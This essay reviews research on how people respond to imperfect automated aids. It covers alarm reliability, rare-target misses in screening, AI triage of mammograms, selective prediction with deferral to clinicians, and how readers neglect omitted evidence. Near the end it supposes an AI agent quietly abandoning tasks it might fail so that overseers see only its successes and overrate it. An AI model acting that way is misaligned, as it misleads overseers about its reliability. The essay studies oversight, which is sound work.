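If acting on a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one, an operator who can't check alarms should act on all of them when most are true and ignore all of them when most are false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding main task and alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a habit called probability matching. Only about 10 per cent used an all-or-none strategy.

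Matching, or acting on the same share of alarms as are true, can be less accurate than acting on every alarm. If 75 per cent of alarms are true, someone who acts on all of them is right 75 per cent of the time. If she acts on a random three-quarters of them, she is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Matching does better than this only if she has some way of telling which alarms are true.

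Manzey and colleagues found much less matching in an experiment with 56 students who couldn't check the alarms. Average response rates rose with the share of true alarms, which looked like matching, but individuals differed widely. In the three groups where at most half the alarms were true, 16 of 35 students ignored over 90 per cent of the alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. Ignoring nearly every alarm is an extreme form of the "cry-wolf effect", and here it was often rational. When only one alarm in ten is true, an operator who ignores them all is right nine times in ten and has more time for other work.

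The researchers then let another 80 students check each alarm before deciding. A check took about eight seconds and was always accurate, but students could not work on their other task, ordering chemicals, while checking. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even in the group where 90 per cent of alarms were false, students checked nearly every alarm, and nobody ignored 90 per cent or more of them.

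The experiment's scoring rules show roughly how much checking was warranted. Students gained two points for a correct decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one, a difference of four points. They also earned 1.5 points for each correct order for chemicals. In the first experiment, students in the three groups with the fewest true alarms completed an order about every ten seconds, so in the eight seconds a check took they could have earned a little over one point. A check was therefore worthwhile once the chance of a wrong decision without it reached just under 30 per cent. Students should have ignored alarms that were true 10 per cent of the time, checked those that were true half the time, and acted without checking on those that were true 90 per cent of the time. At 30 and 70 per cent, checking made little difference to the expected score.

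Students came close to this at the upper end, where acting directly was the most common response when 90 per cent of alarms were true, but they checked far too much at the lower end. Another 60 students did the same when a check took 14 seconds, which raised the threshold to about 50 per cent. Checking was still the most common response in every group except the 90 per cent one, and only three students ignored more than 80 per cent of alarms.

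Manzey and colleagues point out that students accepted a 10 per cent risk of reworking a sound container but not a 10 per cent risk of passing a faulty one, although the scoring treated the two errors alike. Perhaps the students were thinking of a real chemical plant. A student who considered a missed fault three times as bad as the scoring did would have had reason to check even when one alarm in ten was true. But the students' checking depended on having time. Schuler reports that when the researchers added another task in a fourth experiment, people began to ignore alarms again. Someone working through a long run of mostly harmless permission prompts may be in a similar position.

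Schuler combined results from experiments in which people did two tasks at once. People more often acted on alarms without checking as the alarms became more trustworthy, and more often relied on silence without checking as silence became more trustworthy. People therefore adjust in the right direction. But an operator who knows the consequences of each choice should change her behaviour sharply at a threshold of trustworthiness, and a smooth rise across groups can't show whether individuals do that.

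### Is an aid below 70 per cent worse than none?

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance. A line fitted to the scores crossed zero where the aid was right 70 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 63 to 77 per cent). Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than improve it, and they proposed this as a simple rule for designers.

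In every study included, people could still see the raw data and could have ignored a bad aid, so any harm had to come from distraction, the effort of monitoring the aid, or relying on it too much or too little.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, re-examined the rule for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was deciding where to display warnings of possible aircraft conflicts. They measured the size of each effect, not just its statistical significance, and dropped studies without a proper comparison group. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave a similar crossover of 65 per cent, but with a confidence interval of 39 to 72 per cent. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped.

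The crossover also depended on two studies by the same research group, including the joystick study by Dixon and colleagues. These supplied all nine comparisons in which an aid did harm, so without them there was no crossover to estimate. Elsewhere in the data, an aid that was right 67 per cent of the time improved performance on a visual search task by about three standard deviations, a very large benefit.

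A reliability figure also depends on what counts as a case. The administration's conflict-warning software scored above the 70 per cent threshold when Rein and colleagues gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it was right not to flag. When they gave it no credit for those pairs, it scored below even the lower end of the confidence interval. The joystick study also showed that two equally reliable aids can have different effects if one raises false alarms and the other misses faults. Seventy per cent is therefore a poor cut-off for deciding whether to install an aid. The evidence does support the narrower claim that a poor aid can harm performance when people are busy with a second task.

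### When targets become rare

Baggage screeners and radiologists search queues of images for targets that are usually absent. A machine that sorts the images first will change how often targets appear, which matters because people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Their volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers also gave up quickly, often in less time than it usually took them to find one.

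In a longer series of experiments, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and his colleagues found that rare targets changed people's response criterion but not their discrimination. People became less willing to report a target, so they missed more targets but also raised fewer false alarms. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected that some of these misses were slips of the hand by people who had got used to pressing "absent". When they let people correct their last answer, the rise in misses largely vanished. Wolfe's group replied with harder searches in which it persisted despite the chance to correct, so slips seem to explain only some of the misses.

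Whether the change in criterion is a mistake depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a searcher with a d′ of 2 only wants to give as many right answers as possible, she should miss about 16 per cent of targets when half the pictures contain one. When one in a hundred does, she should miss about 90 per cent, because if she kept the old criterion, almost all her reports of a target would be wrong. By that standard, Wolfe's volunteers became less willing to report targets, but not nearly enough. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, however, she should use the same criterion at 1 per cent as she would at 50 per cent when the two errors are equally bad. Airports and cancer clinics are closer to this second case.

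Training doesn't remove the effect. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a breast-screening service, spread over months so that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers, compared with 12 per cent when reading the same images as a single set, half of which showed cancer.

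### Mammograms sorted by risk

A triage program that sorts mammograms creates one queue in which cancer is more common and another in which it is rarer. The prevalence effect suggests that radiologists will report cancer more readily in the first queue and miss it more often in the second. Changing how readily they report cancer is partly justified, for the reasons given in the filter calculation. But they may also search the second queue less carefully, which is dangerous because any cancer there is one the program has missed.

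The largest randomised test of such a system is the Swedish MASAI trial, which enrolled nearly 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

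In results published in 2025, radiologists in the AI group made 44 per cent fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. To find out how many cancers the radiologists had missed, the researchers counted the women who developed symptoms and were diagnosed before their next screening. There were 1.55 of these "interval cancers" per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, according to results published in the *Lancet* in January 2026. The confidence interval ran from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 per cent more. This showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by the trial's 20 per cent margin, but not that it was better. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the control group. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer received a negative result.

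Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between scheduled screenings, work somewhat like an audit sample because they can reveal errors in examinations that both the program and the radiologist cleared.

The trial compared two complete arrangements, so it can't show how seeing a low score affected radiologists. Radiologists reading the low-risk queue may well have searched less carefully, but any extra misses did not outweigh the benefits of the scores, marks and second readings by more than the trial's margin.

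In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography* (2025), Jessie Gommers and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without AI support. With the AI's scores and marks, the radiologists were better overall at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. They spent more time looking at the areas that contained cancers, and their gaze covered less of the rest of the breast. This is an efficient way to search if the program has marked the right place, but a cancer outside the marks would get less attention. Half of the mammograms had cancer, so the experiment can't show how radiologists behave in a queue where almost every case is normal.

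### Graded alarms, base rates and planted threats

A graded alarm distinguishes "possible fault" from "probable fault" instead of only sounding or staying silent. By Blackwell's theorem it should be at least as useful as a two-level alarm that merges its grades, but the experiments Schuler reviews found only modest benefits. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues gave six students about 8,000 trials with either a two-level or a four-level alarm, and the four-level alarm helped only when the students' other task was difficult. In a 2017 radar simulation, Fletcher and colleagues found that a graded alarm changed where people looked and how willing they were to report a target, but did not make them better at telling targets from non-targets. Graded alarms may therefore help busy operators decide what to look at first, but there is little evidence that they help people judge what they find.

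Another remedy is to tell people how often the alarm is right, though the choice of number matters. Schuler describes a combat-identification experiment in which people relied on an aid more appropriately after learning its positive predictive value. In a flight simulation, learning the aid's hit rate (the share of faults it caught) brought no improvement. An operator who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be true. To work that out from the hit rate, she also needs the false-alarm rate and the base rate, and must combine all three correctly.

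Counts make it easier to work out how likely an alarm is to be true. In a study of 48 physicians that Schuler cites, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave some diagnostic problems as probabilities and others as counts of patients. The physicians worked out the chance of disease correctly in 10 per cent of cases with probabilities and 46 per cent with counts. Telling an operator that 40 of the last 72 alarms were true is probably more useful than giving a hit rate of 100 per cent. In Schuler's own experiments, however, people who received such information adjusted only slightly faster than people who had to learn from experience.

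Telling people the base rate can also make them miss more cases. A radiologist who learns that cancer is very rare in her queue has good reason to report it less readily, and she may also search less. She also needs to know how much harm a miss does and roughly how long to spend on each image.

Airports try to keep screeners alert with threat image projection software, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener whether she caught them. This makes threats seem more common and gives her feedback that real bags rarely provide. A 2007 study by Wolfe and his colleagues gives the principle some experimental support. Several attempts to make people keep looking for rare targets failed, but short bursts of practice with common targets and feedback on every answer worked. People kept the more cautious criterion they had adopted during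 practice when targets became rare again and feedback stopped.

The benefit came from a change in criterion, so it brings more false alarms, which means an airport has to open more harmless bags. The laboratory bursts also contained far more targets than a working screener would see, so they don't show how well occasional planted images work at a checkpoint.

Planted items can also show how often a reviewer misses errors, because whoever planted them knows the right answer. If the finance officer's company adds 20 false claims to the 50 that its filter flags, and she approves six of the 20, it can estimate that she misses roughly 30% of false claims. To test the filter as well, the company has to plant the false claims before the filter runs. Even then, the result applies only to errors like the planted ones, so the company still needs an audit sample to find other kinds.

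## Diagnostic aids that withhold their doubtful predictions

Some diagnostic aids use selective prediction, also called deferral. They answer where they are likely to be right and openly leave the other cases to the human. An alarm's silence, by contrast, implies that nothing looked wrong. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a program that looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. An ordinary program has to call every image positive or negative, while a selective one can decline to answer when it isn't confident enough of either.

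*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that sorts pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and defers the doubtful ones to people. The cameras take far more pictures than conservation workers can sort, and about seven in ten show no animal because heat or wind set off the camera. The program scores each picture for the presence of an animal and defers when the score falls within a middle band, which happens for about 1 per cent of pictures. It was right on 97.8 per cent of the pictures it kept and 57.7 per cent of those it deferred, so it was much more likely to be wrong on the pictures it deferred. The researchers estimate that people would look at about 1,000 pictures a month instead of 109,000, and spend at most about three hours on them instead of 302.

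Designers often estimate how accurate the model and its users will be together before anyone has used the model. They combine the model's answers on the cases it keeps with answers that people gave earlier, without any AI, on the rest. The estimate is sound only if people who read "the model defers to you" decide exactly as they would without a model.

### Four messages about the same pictures

Bondi and colleagues tested this on 198 people recruited online. After training, each person judged 80 pictures on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present". Each picture came with one of four messages: that the AI had deferred, what it predicted, both, or neither. Everyone saw 20 pictures with each message. The AI had deferred on all 80, though the participants didn't know this, and the researchers had picked the pictures so that its predictions were right half the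 time.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Deferral not mentioned** | 58.4% correct | about 56% |
| **Deferral mentioned** | 61.9% correct | about 59% |

The figures on the right are calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Overall, people were right 60.4 per cent of the time when they knew about the deferral and 57.4 per cent when they didn't. Seeing the prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2 to 57.8 per cent.

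The predictions did harm because a wrong one, shown on its own, lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points compared with no message, while a right one raised it by only 5.1. People mostly agreed with the program already on the pictures it got right, so its prediction could add little. They were close to guessing on the pictures it got wrong, and easily swayed.

It is less clear why mentioning the deferral helped. Bondi and colleagues think people took it as a sign of a difficult picture and concentrated harder, but they didn't record how long anyone looked. People may also have assumed the unmarked pictures were routine and looked at them less carefully, although these were just as difficult. Part of the 3.5-point gap between the two left-hand cells would then come from people taking less care over the unmarked pictures. A group that had never heard of the AI could have separated the two explanations,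 but the experiment didn't include one. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other datasets, other uses or people with more expertise.

### Three possible causes of breathlessness

*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The test used written descriptions of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these, or none. For every patient, clinicians rated the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100 and chose among the three standard treatments.

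Each clinician worked through nine patients online, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see an AI's predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and lung disease. The remaining 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of any doubtful prediction, so they might see scores for two of the conditions but not the third.

Knowing the true diagnoses, Jabbour and colleagues hand-picked 28 of the AI's 135 predictions, spread over 23 patients, to treat as doubtful. The AI was right on only 10 per cent of them. This let them study how clinicians respond to deferrals without also testing how well a program chooses when to defer. Real programs have to estimate their own reliability and may do it badly. Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict the conditions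 of intensive-care patients and found that withholding uncertain predictions could make performance substantially worse. The models often gave low confidence to correct predictions and high confidence to wrong ones, particularly for conditions that were rare in the data. The Stanford AI Lab also warns that abstention can fail to improve accuracy for some subgroups, or even reduce it.

For the 28 doubtful predictions, the revised 2026 version of Jabbour and colleagues' paper gives these results:

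| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Missed treatments are given as a percentage of patients who needed the treatment, and needless treatments as a percentage of those who didn't. Wrong predictions clearly did harm. Withholding them returned needless treatments to about their level without AI, but missed treatments remained 11 points above theirs, a statistically significant difference. A designer who used old records to predict how clinicians would handle the deferred cases would have expected them to miss 31 of every 100 needed treatments, but they missed 42. The drop in treatment accuracy from 62 to 55 per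 cent could be due to chance, as could the increase in missed diagnoses.

The 2025 version concluded that selective prediction nearly maintained clinicians' accuracy, based on figures close to the diagnostic ones above. The revision reports the treatment results first and concludes that accuracy recovered only partly. The earlier abstract also reported 18% more missed diagnoses and 35% more missed treatments, which are relative increases equal to 7 and 11 percentage points.

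Deferrals affected about a fifth of the predictions. Both groups saw the other 107, on which the AI was right 91 per cent of the time. Treatment accuracy on those rose from 76 per cent without AI to 81 per cent in the group that saw every prediction and 83 per cent in the group with deferrals. Weighting both sets by their number of predictions gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73 per cent without AI, 75 per cent with every prediction shown and 77 per cent with the doubtful ones withheld. Selective prediction therefore looks like the best of the three arrangements on total accuracy, at least when someone has chosen almost perfectly which predictions to withhold. The disadvantage falls on patients who have a condition for which the program gave no prediction.

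### Worse judgement or more reluctance

Clinicians could fail to give more of the treatments patients need because they have become worse at telling who needs one, or because they have become more reluctant to treat anyone. The measures d′ and c, introduced earlier for accepting and rejecting outputs, can help separate these two causes. Here H is the share of patients needing a treatment who got it, and F is the share of patients not needing it who got it. A negative c means clinicians lean towards treating, or towards diagnosing a condition.

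| | d′, treatment | c, treatment | d′, diagnosis | c, diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.75 | −0.12 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Wrong predictions shown | 0.10 | −0.18 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Predictions withheld | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

These values are approximate arithmetic from the published rates, which are themselves estimates from statistical models. (They don't quite fit together: error rates of 41 and 42 per cent should give an accuracy of 58 or 59 per cent, but the reported figure is 55.)

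Withholding seems to have made clinicians worse at telling which patients needed treatment, as well as more reluctant to treat. If they had only become more reluctant, a rise in missed treatments to 42 per cent should have come with a fall in needless ones to about 29 per cent. Needless treatments stayed at 41 per cent, so d′, which measures how well clinicians told the two groups of patients apart, fell from 0.75 to 0.43.

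The diagnostic figures don't show any such loss. Clinicians with deferrals told sick patients from healthy ones about as well as they had without AI, but were more reluctant to diagnose a condition. The same people made both sets of judgements about the same patients, so it would be odd if deferrals had damaged one ability and spared the other. The confidence interval for needless treatments, 19 to 68 per cent, also includes the 29 per cent expected if clinicians had become more reluctant but no worse at telling patients apart. The greater reluctance appears in both sets of figures and is the safer finding.

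### Possible reasons for the missed treatments

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. To prevent this, the researchers had required everyone in the deferral group to pick the correct meaning of a deferral from three options before continuing. The correct answer was that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Clinicians who can recognise that answer may still feel, a few patients later, that a blank next to "heart failure" is mildly reassuring. If so, they should make fewer diagnoses, both right and wrong, and the diagnostic figures show this. The treatment figures fit only partly, because needless treatments didn't fall.

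The predictions that remained on the screen may also have drawn the clinicians' attention. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and none for heart failure will probably think of pneumonia first. She can't have forgotten heart failure completely, because the survey required her to rate it. Hospital software might not require this, so the effect could be larger there. If the visible scores had made those conditions seem more likely than they were, we would expect more needless treatment for them in the group with deferrals. The rates were about the same, at 16 per cent with deferrals and 17 per cent without. But this is a weak test, because most of these predictions concerned patients for whom the AI had withheld nothing.

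A visible score could also lead to missed treatments because a clinician who has found one good explanation for a patient's breathlessness may see less need to look for another. Withholding all three predictions for some patients would help to separate this effect from that of the deferral message. If clinicians still missed more treatments with no scores on the screen, the message would be the likelier cause.

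The order of the cases is a more serious problem. Everyone saw the patients without AI first, so tiredness or a growing habit of ticking fewer boxes could look like an effect of deferral. Missed treatments did not increase for the conditions with visible predictions. The rate was 15 per cent without AI, 13 per cent in the group that saw every prediction and 11 per cent in the group with deferrals. This counts somewhat against tiredness, although good predictions could have hidden its effect.

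The comparison between the two AI groups is the only one that is randomised and free of this problem, because both groups saw the AI at the same point in the survey. The two groups missed treatments at almost the same rate, 41 and 42 per cent, but the rate of needless treatments was 55 per cent when wrong predictions were shown and 41 per cent when they were withheld. So there is good reason to think that withholding a wrong prediction is better than showing it. The claim that deferrals make clinicians miss treatments, however, depends on the comparison with the earlier patients. Testing it properly would have required a third group that worked through all nine patients without AI.

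### What a deferral warrants

The cases an AI defers on are usually hard for people too, so deciding as if there were no AI isn't quite the right response either. Without AI, the clinicians in Jabbour's study made the right treatment decision for 76 per cent of the conditions the model mostly got right and 62 per cent of those it mostly got wrong. In Bondi's experiment, people who didn't see the program's prediction were right on 66.3 per cent of the pictures it had classified correctly and 50.5 per cent of the others.

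A clinician who reads that the model has deferred should therefore expect to be wrong more often than usual. By the threshold rule, that is a reason to spend longer on the case, order another test or ask a colleague. She should not take the deferral as a sign that the disease is less likely unless she knows that the model defers more often on healthy patients.

Jabbour's clinicians seem to have noticed the difficulty. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the patients with doubtful predictions at 1.17 on average without AI and 1.27 with deferrals. But the typical clinician in the deferral group took 20 minutes over the whole survey, compared with 19 in the other group. This very rough measure shows no sign of much extra scrutiny. The clinicians couldn't order a test or consult anyone, so they could check only by thinking for longer.

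The two experiments disagree less than they appear to. Both found that people did worse when they saw an unreliable prediction. They differ on whether people do better or worse after a deferral than without one, but they used different baselines for that comparison. Bondi and colleagues used unmarked pictures scattered among the marked ones, while Jabbour and colleagues used patients the clinicians had seen before they heard of the AI. Bondi's comparison makes deferral look better than it is if people took less care over the unmarked pictures, and Jabbour's makes it look worse than it is if clinicians tired during the survey.

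The tasks also differed. Bondi's participants answered one question per picture, so when the prediction was hidden they had no other AI output to weigh, whereas Jabbour's clinicians had to combine a deferral on one condition with scores for the others. Hired volunteers who are barely better than chance also have more to gain from concentrating than clinicians who regularly treat such patients. Bondi and colleagues reported accuracy without separating missed animals from reports of animals that weren't there. Their participants may also have become more or less inclined to report an animal, and an accuracy figure for a balanced set of pictures could easily hide that change.

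### After the system has abstained

Abstentions can also change how people treat the advice they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or paying down debt. Participants chose an option, saw an AI's message and could then change their minds. One group received advice every time. The other read that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, and on two of the first six decisions saw only "No advice available". The researchers had in fact picked those two at random, and all the advice in both groups recommended a good option.

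On the last two decisions, when both groups received advice, the abstentions raised acceptance of the advice from 38.2 to 53.3 per cent among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who rated their own financial skills most highly. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 per cent. The difference between these two effects is statistically significant, though the fall on its own could be chance.

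Participants had been told that the AI would advise selectively, which gave them some reason to take its remaining advice more seriously, but only the self-rated experts did. The researchers found no evidence that abstentions raised these experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations, so their reliance seems to have changed without a matching change in trust. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' behaviour to relief from the effort of repeatedly weighing advice. Experts who always got advice did accept less of it as the session went on, and those who saw abstentions reported less mental effort afterwards. But the researchers estimate that this relief explains only about 2.3 points of the 15-percentage-point difference in acceptance.

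Accepting more advice was an improvement here because the advice was never wrong. The experiment can't show whether abstentions would also make self-rated experts accept more bad advice, and a program that abstains on its doubtful cases will still make some confident mistakes.

### Messages, training and answering first

A clinician who reads "The model defers to you" doesn't learn why the model deferred or how common the disease is among patients on whom it defers. A fuller message might read: "No prediction for heart failure. Of the last 100 patients for whom the model gave none, 40 had it." Clinicians could see from this that no prediction doesn't mean no disease. The message also uses counts, which helped the physicians in Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's experiment. A hospital would have to follow up the patients on whom the model deferred to get the number. Neither Bondi's nor Jabbour's team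 tried such a message, so its benefit is a guess.

Jabbour and colleagues think that formal training might help clinicians remember to consider a deferred condition. One result from their survey hints that experience with clinical decision support tools matters. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool, missed treatments rose from 30 per cent without AI to 43 per cent with deferrals. Among the 78 who had used one, they rose from 35 to 37 per cent. This comparison is exploratory, and the researchers didn't test its statistical significance because the study was too small. Only 37 of the experienced clinicians saw deferrals. The experienced group was also older on average and included more men and fully trained physicians. The two groups differed little in missed diagnoses, which rose by 8 points among clinicians without experience and 5 points among those with it.

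Another remedy is to have people answer before they know whether the system will advise them. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) had 1,096 online workers estimate how likely criminal defendants were to violate the terms of their pretrial release. In one group, a program compared each worker's estimate with its own and showed its own only when doing so seemed likely to help, which was 37 per cent of the time. Otherwise the worker's first estimate stood, so withholding the program's estimate could not change the worker's answer in that case.

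Workers with selective advice scored 0.781 on a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The score was 0.770 for workers who always saw the program's estimate after giving their own, and 0.719 for those with no advice. The program alone would have scored 0.801, though the workers with selective advice did slightly better than the program on another measure.

The kinds of error changed here too. Noti and Chen counted an estimate above 30 per cent as "high risk". Workers with selective advice wrongly rated 23 per cent of the harmless defendants as high risk, compared with 38 per cent for workers who always got advice. But they also rated 51 per cent of the defendants who went on to violate their terms as low risk, against 42 per cent for the other group. Their d′ was higher, at about 0.71 against 0.51, which means they told the two kinds of defendant apart better, but they also leaned more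 towards "low risk".

Noti and Chen also found that people followed advice more when they received it less often, even when the program gave it at random. People may therefore be more likely to follow the few wrong estimates that a selective program does show.

Answering first also takes time. It would defeat the purpose of the Serengeti program, because the conservation workers would again have to judge all 109,000 pictures a month.

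## Evidence selected before the reader sees it

A clinician who reads "The model defers to you" can see that a prediction is missing. Often, though, readers get no sign that anything is missing, as when a vendor's brochure leaves out a test that its product failed, or a program quotes three web pages and drops a fourth. Readers then have to infer what might have been left out from what they are shown. Economists have described conditions under which readers can do this perfectly, and have tested in the laboratory how well people do it.

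### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) argued that a seller may gain nothing by keeping quiet about poor quality. Suppose an independent laboratory has graded an AI agent that handles expense claims from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. The vendor can show a buyer the laboratory's certificate or say nothing. The better the buyer expects the agent to be, the more she will pay.

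If no vendor ever showed a certificate, silence would tell the buyer nothing and her best guess would be 3. Vendors with a 4 or a 5 would then do better to show theirs, which changes what silence means:

| Grades still silent | Buyer's best guess on silence | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

In the end every vendor with a grade above 1 discloses it, and the buyer reads silence as a 1. The argument rests on these premises:

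1. The vendor knows the grade.
2. The vendor can prove it at no cost and can't fake it.
3. The buyer knows that the vendor has a grade.
4. The vendor always wants the buyer to think better of the product, and the buyer knows this.
5. The buyer draws the right conclusion from silence, and the vendor expects her to.

Small departures from these assumptions stop the process early. If showing the certificate costs as much as three-quarters of a grade is worth, a vendor with a 2 stays silent, because disclosing gains it only half a grade. If half of all vendors never had their agents tested, a silent vendor may have no grade to disclose. The buyer's best guess at a silent vendor's grade is then about 2.6, and vendors with a 1 or a 2 can stay silent and pass as untested. If vendors could fake certificates, everyone would show a 5 and the buyer would learn nothing.

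*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted on their stated beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

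The receivers' mistake therefore lay largely in what they believed, rather than in a failure to act on it. Such a mistake also gives senders a reason to stay silent. If buyers in the vendor example guess 2.5 when they see no certificate, vendors with a 1 or a 2 do better by not showing one. The silent vendors' average grade is then 1.5, so buyers overestimate it by a full grade. Buyers could discover this if they learned the real grade after every silence, but overseers usually can't, because omitted items stay hidden unless somebody audits them.

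### Selection neglect

Selection neglect means treating the evidence one sees as if nothing had been left out. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied it in an experiment where a computer used a fixed rule to select what participants saw, so no sender was trying to mislead them. Participants had to pass a quiz on the experiment's rules before they could begin.

Participants in a University of Bonn laboratory estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each person saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess and left out the rest. If there were fewer than three numbers on that side, it added others at random.

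In one task, people first saw 150 and then 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Two more numbers were missing, and both must have been below 100, or the computer would have shown them. Numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate for the average of all six is (520 + 140) / 6, or 110. The median answer was 120. In a control group, the computer displayed a 70 in place of each missing number, and the median answer was 110.

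Enke also worked out which method best fitted each person's answers. Of 224 people in three versions of the experiment, 51 (23 per cent) averaged the numbers they could see, and about a third came close to the correct method. Most of the others followed no stable method, though their answers erred in the same direction on average. Among people who answered consistently, 87 per cent either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely, and hardly anyone consistently made a partial correction.

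This pattern suggests that people either think of the missing numbers or don't. They might instead think of them but find the correction too hard. To separate the two explanations, Enke ran a version with eight numbers in which the computer hid four at random. People had no selection to correct for and could count each missing number as 100, so if the visible four averaged 130, the answer was 115. They ignored the hidden numbers about as much as before.

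He then varied how hard the visible numbers were to average. Every missing number was 70, so filling the gap was equally easy throughout. Some participants saw a row of 130s, while others saw numbers such as 150, 104, 148 and 114. On a scale from 0 (fully correct) to 1 (ignoring the missing numbers completely), average neglect was 0.13 with the easy numbers and roughly 0.2 to 0.3 higher with the hard ones. People spent longer on the hard version, so laziness doesn't explain the difference. The arithmetic seems to have kept them from thinking about the missing numbers. A finance officer working through 50 dense claims is probably also prone to overlooking what has been left out.

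When an on-screen reminder told people to think about the numbers they couldn't see, they neglected those numbers about half as much. Another group learned the true average after each round of six practice tasks, but this feedback didn't make them do any better than people without practice. Feedback did help in Jin and colleagues' game, perhaps because a receiver there knows that the sender has said nothing and can learn what silence tends to mean. Someone who has forgotten the hidden numbers learns only that her estimate was off, and may blame chance.

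Readers who overlook how evidence was selected can be misled more when the selector is more skilled. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) had people learn from one another's outcomes in an investment game. Participants showed strong selection neglect, which was more severe when the other investors were more sophisticated. Skilled investors mostly carry out good projects, so their results overstate how well a typical project would do. An AI agent that quietly abandons doubtful tasks could create the same impression. As it gets better at recognising tasks it would fail, its finished work looks better, and an overseer who sees only that work will overrate it more on everything else.

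### Fact-checking with and without a verdict

An AI fact-checker can show a reader its conclusion, the evidence behind it, or both. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared these options on 1,918 sentences from answers the company's Gemini chatbot had given real users. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate.

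The researchers' AI checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. It was right on 87.7 per cent of sentences. Online workers without AI help were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote.

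On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, people did better. The checker was right on 60.5 per cent of them and the workers' majority vote on 71.3 per cent. Sending these sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. (The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences, which flatters the result a little.)

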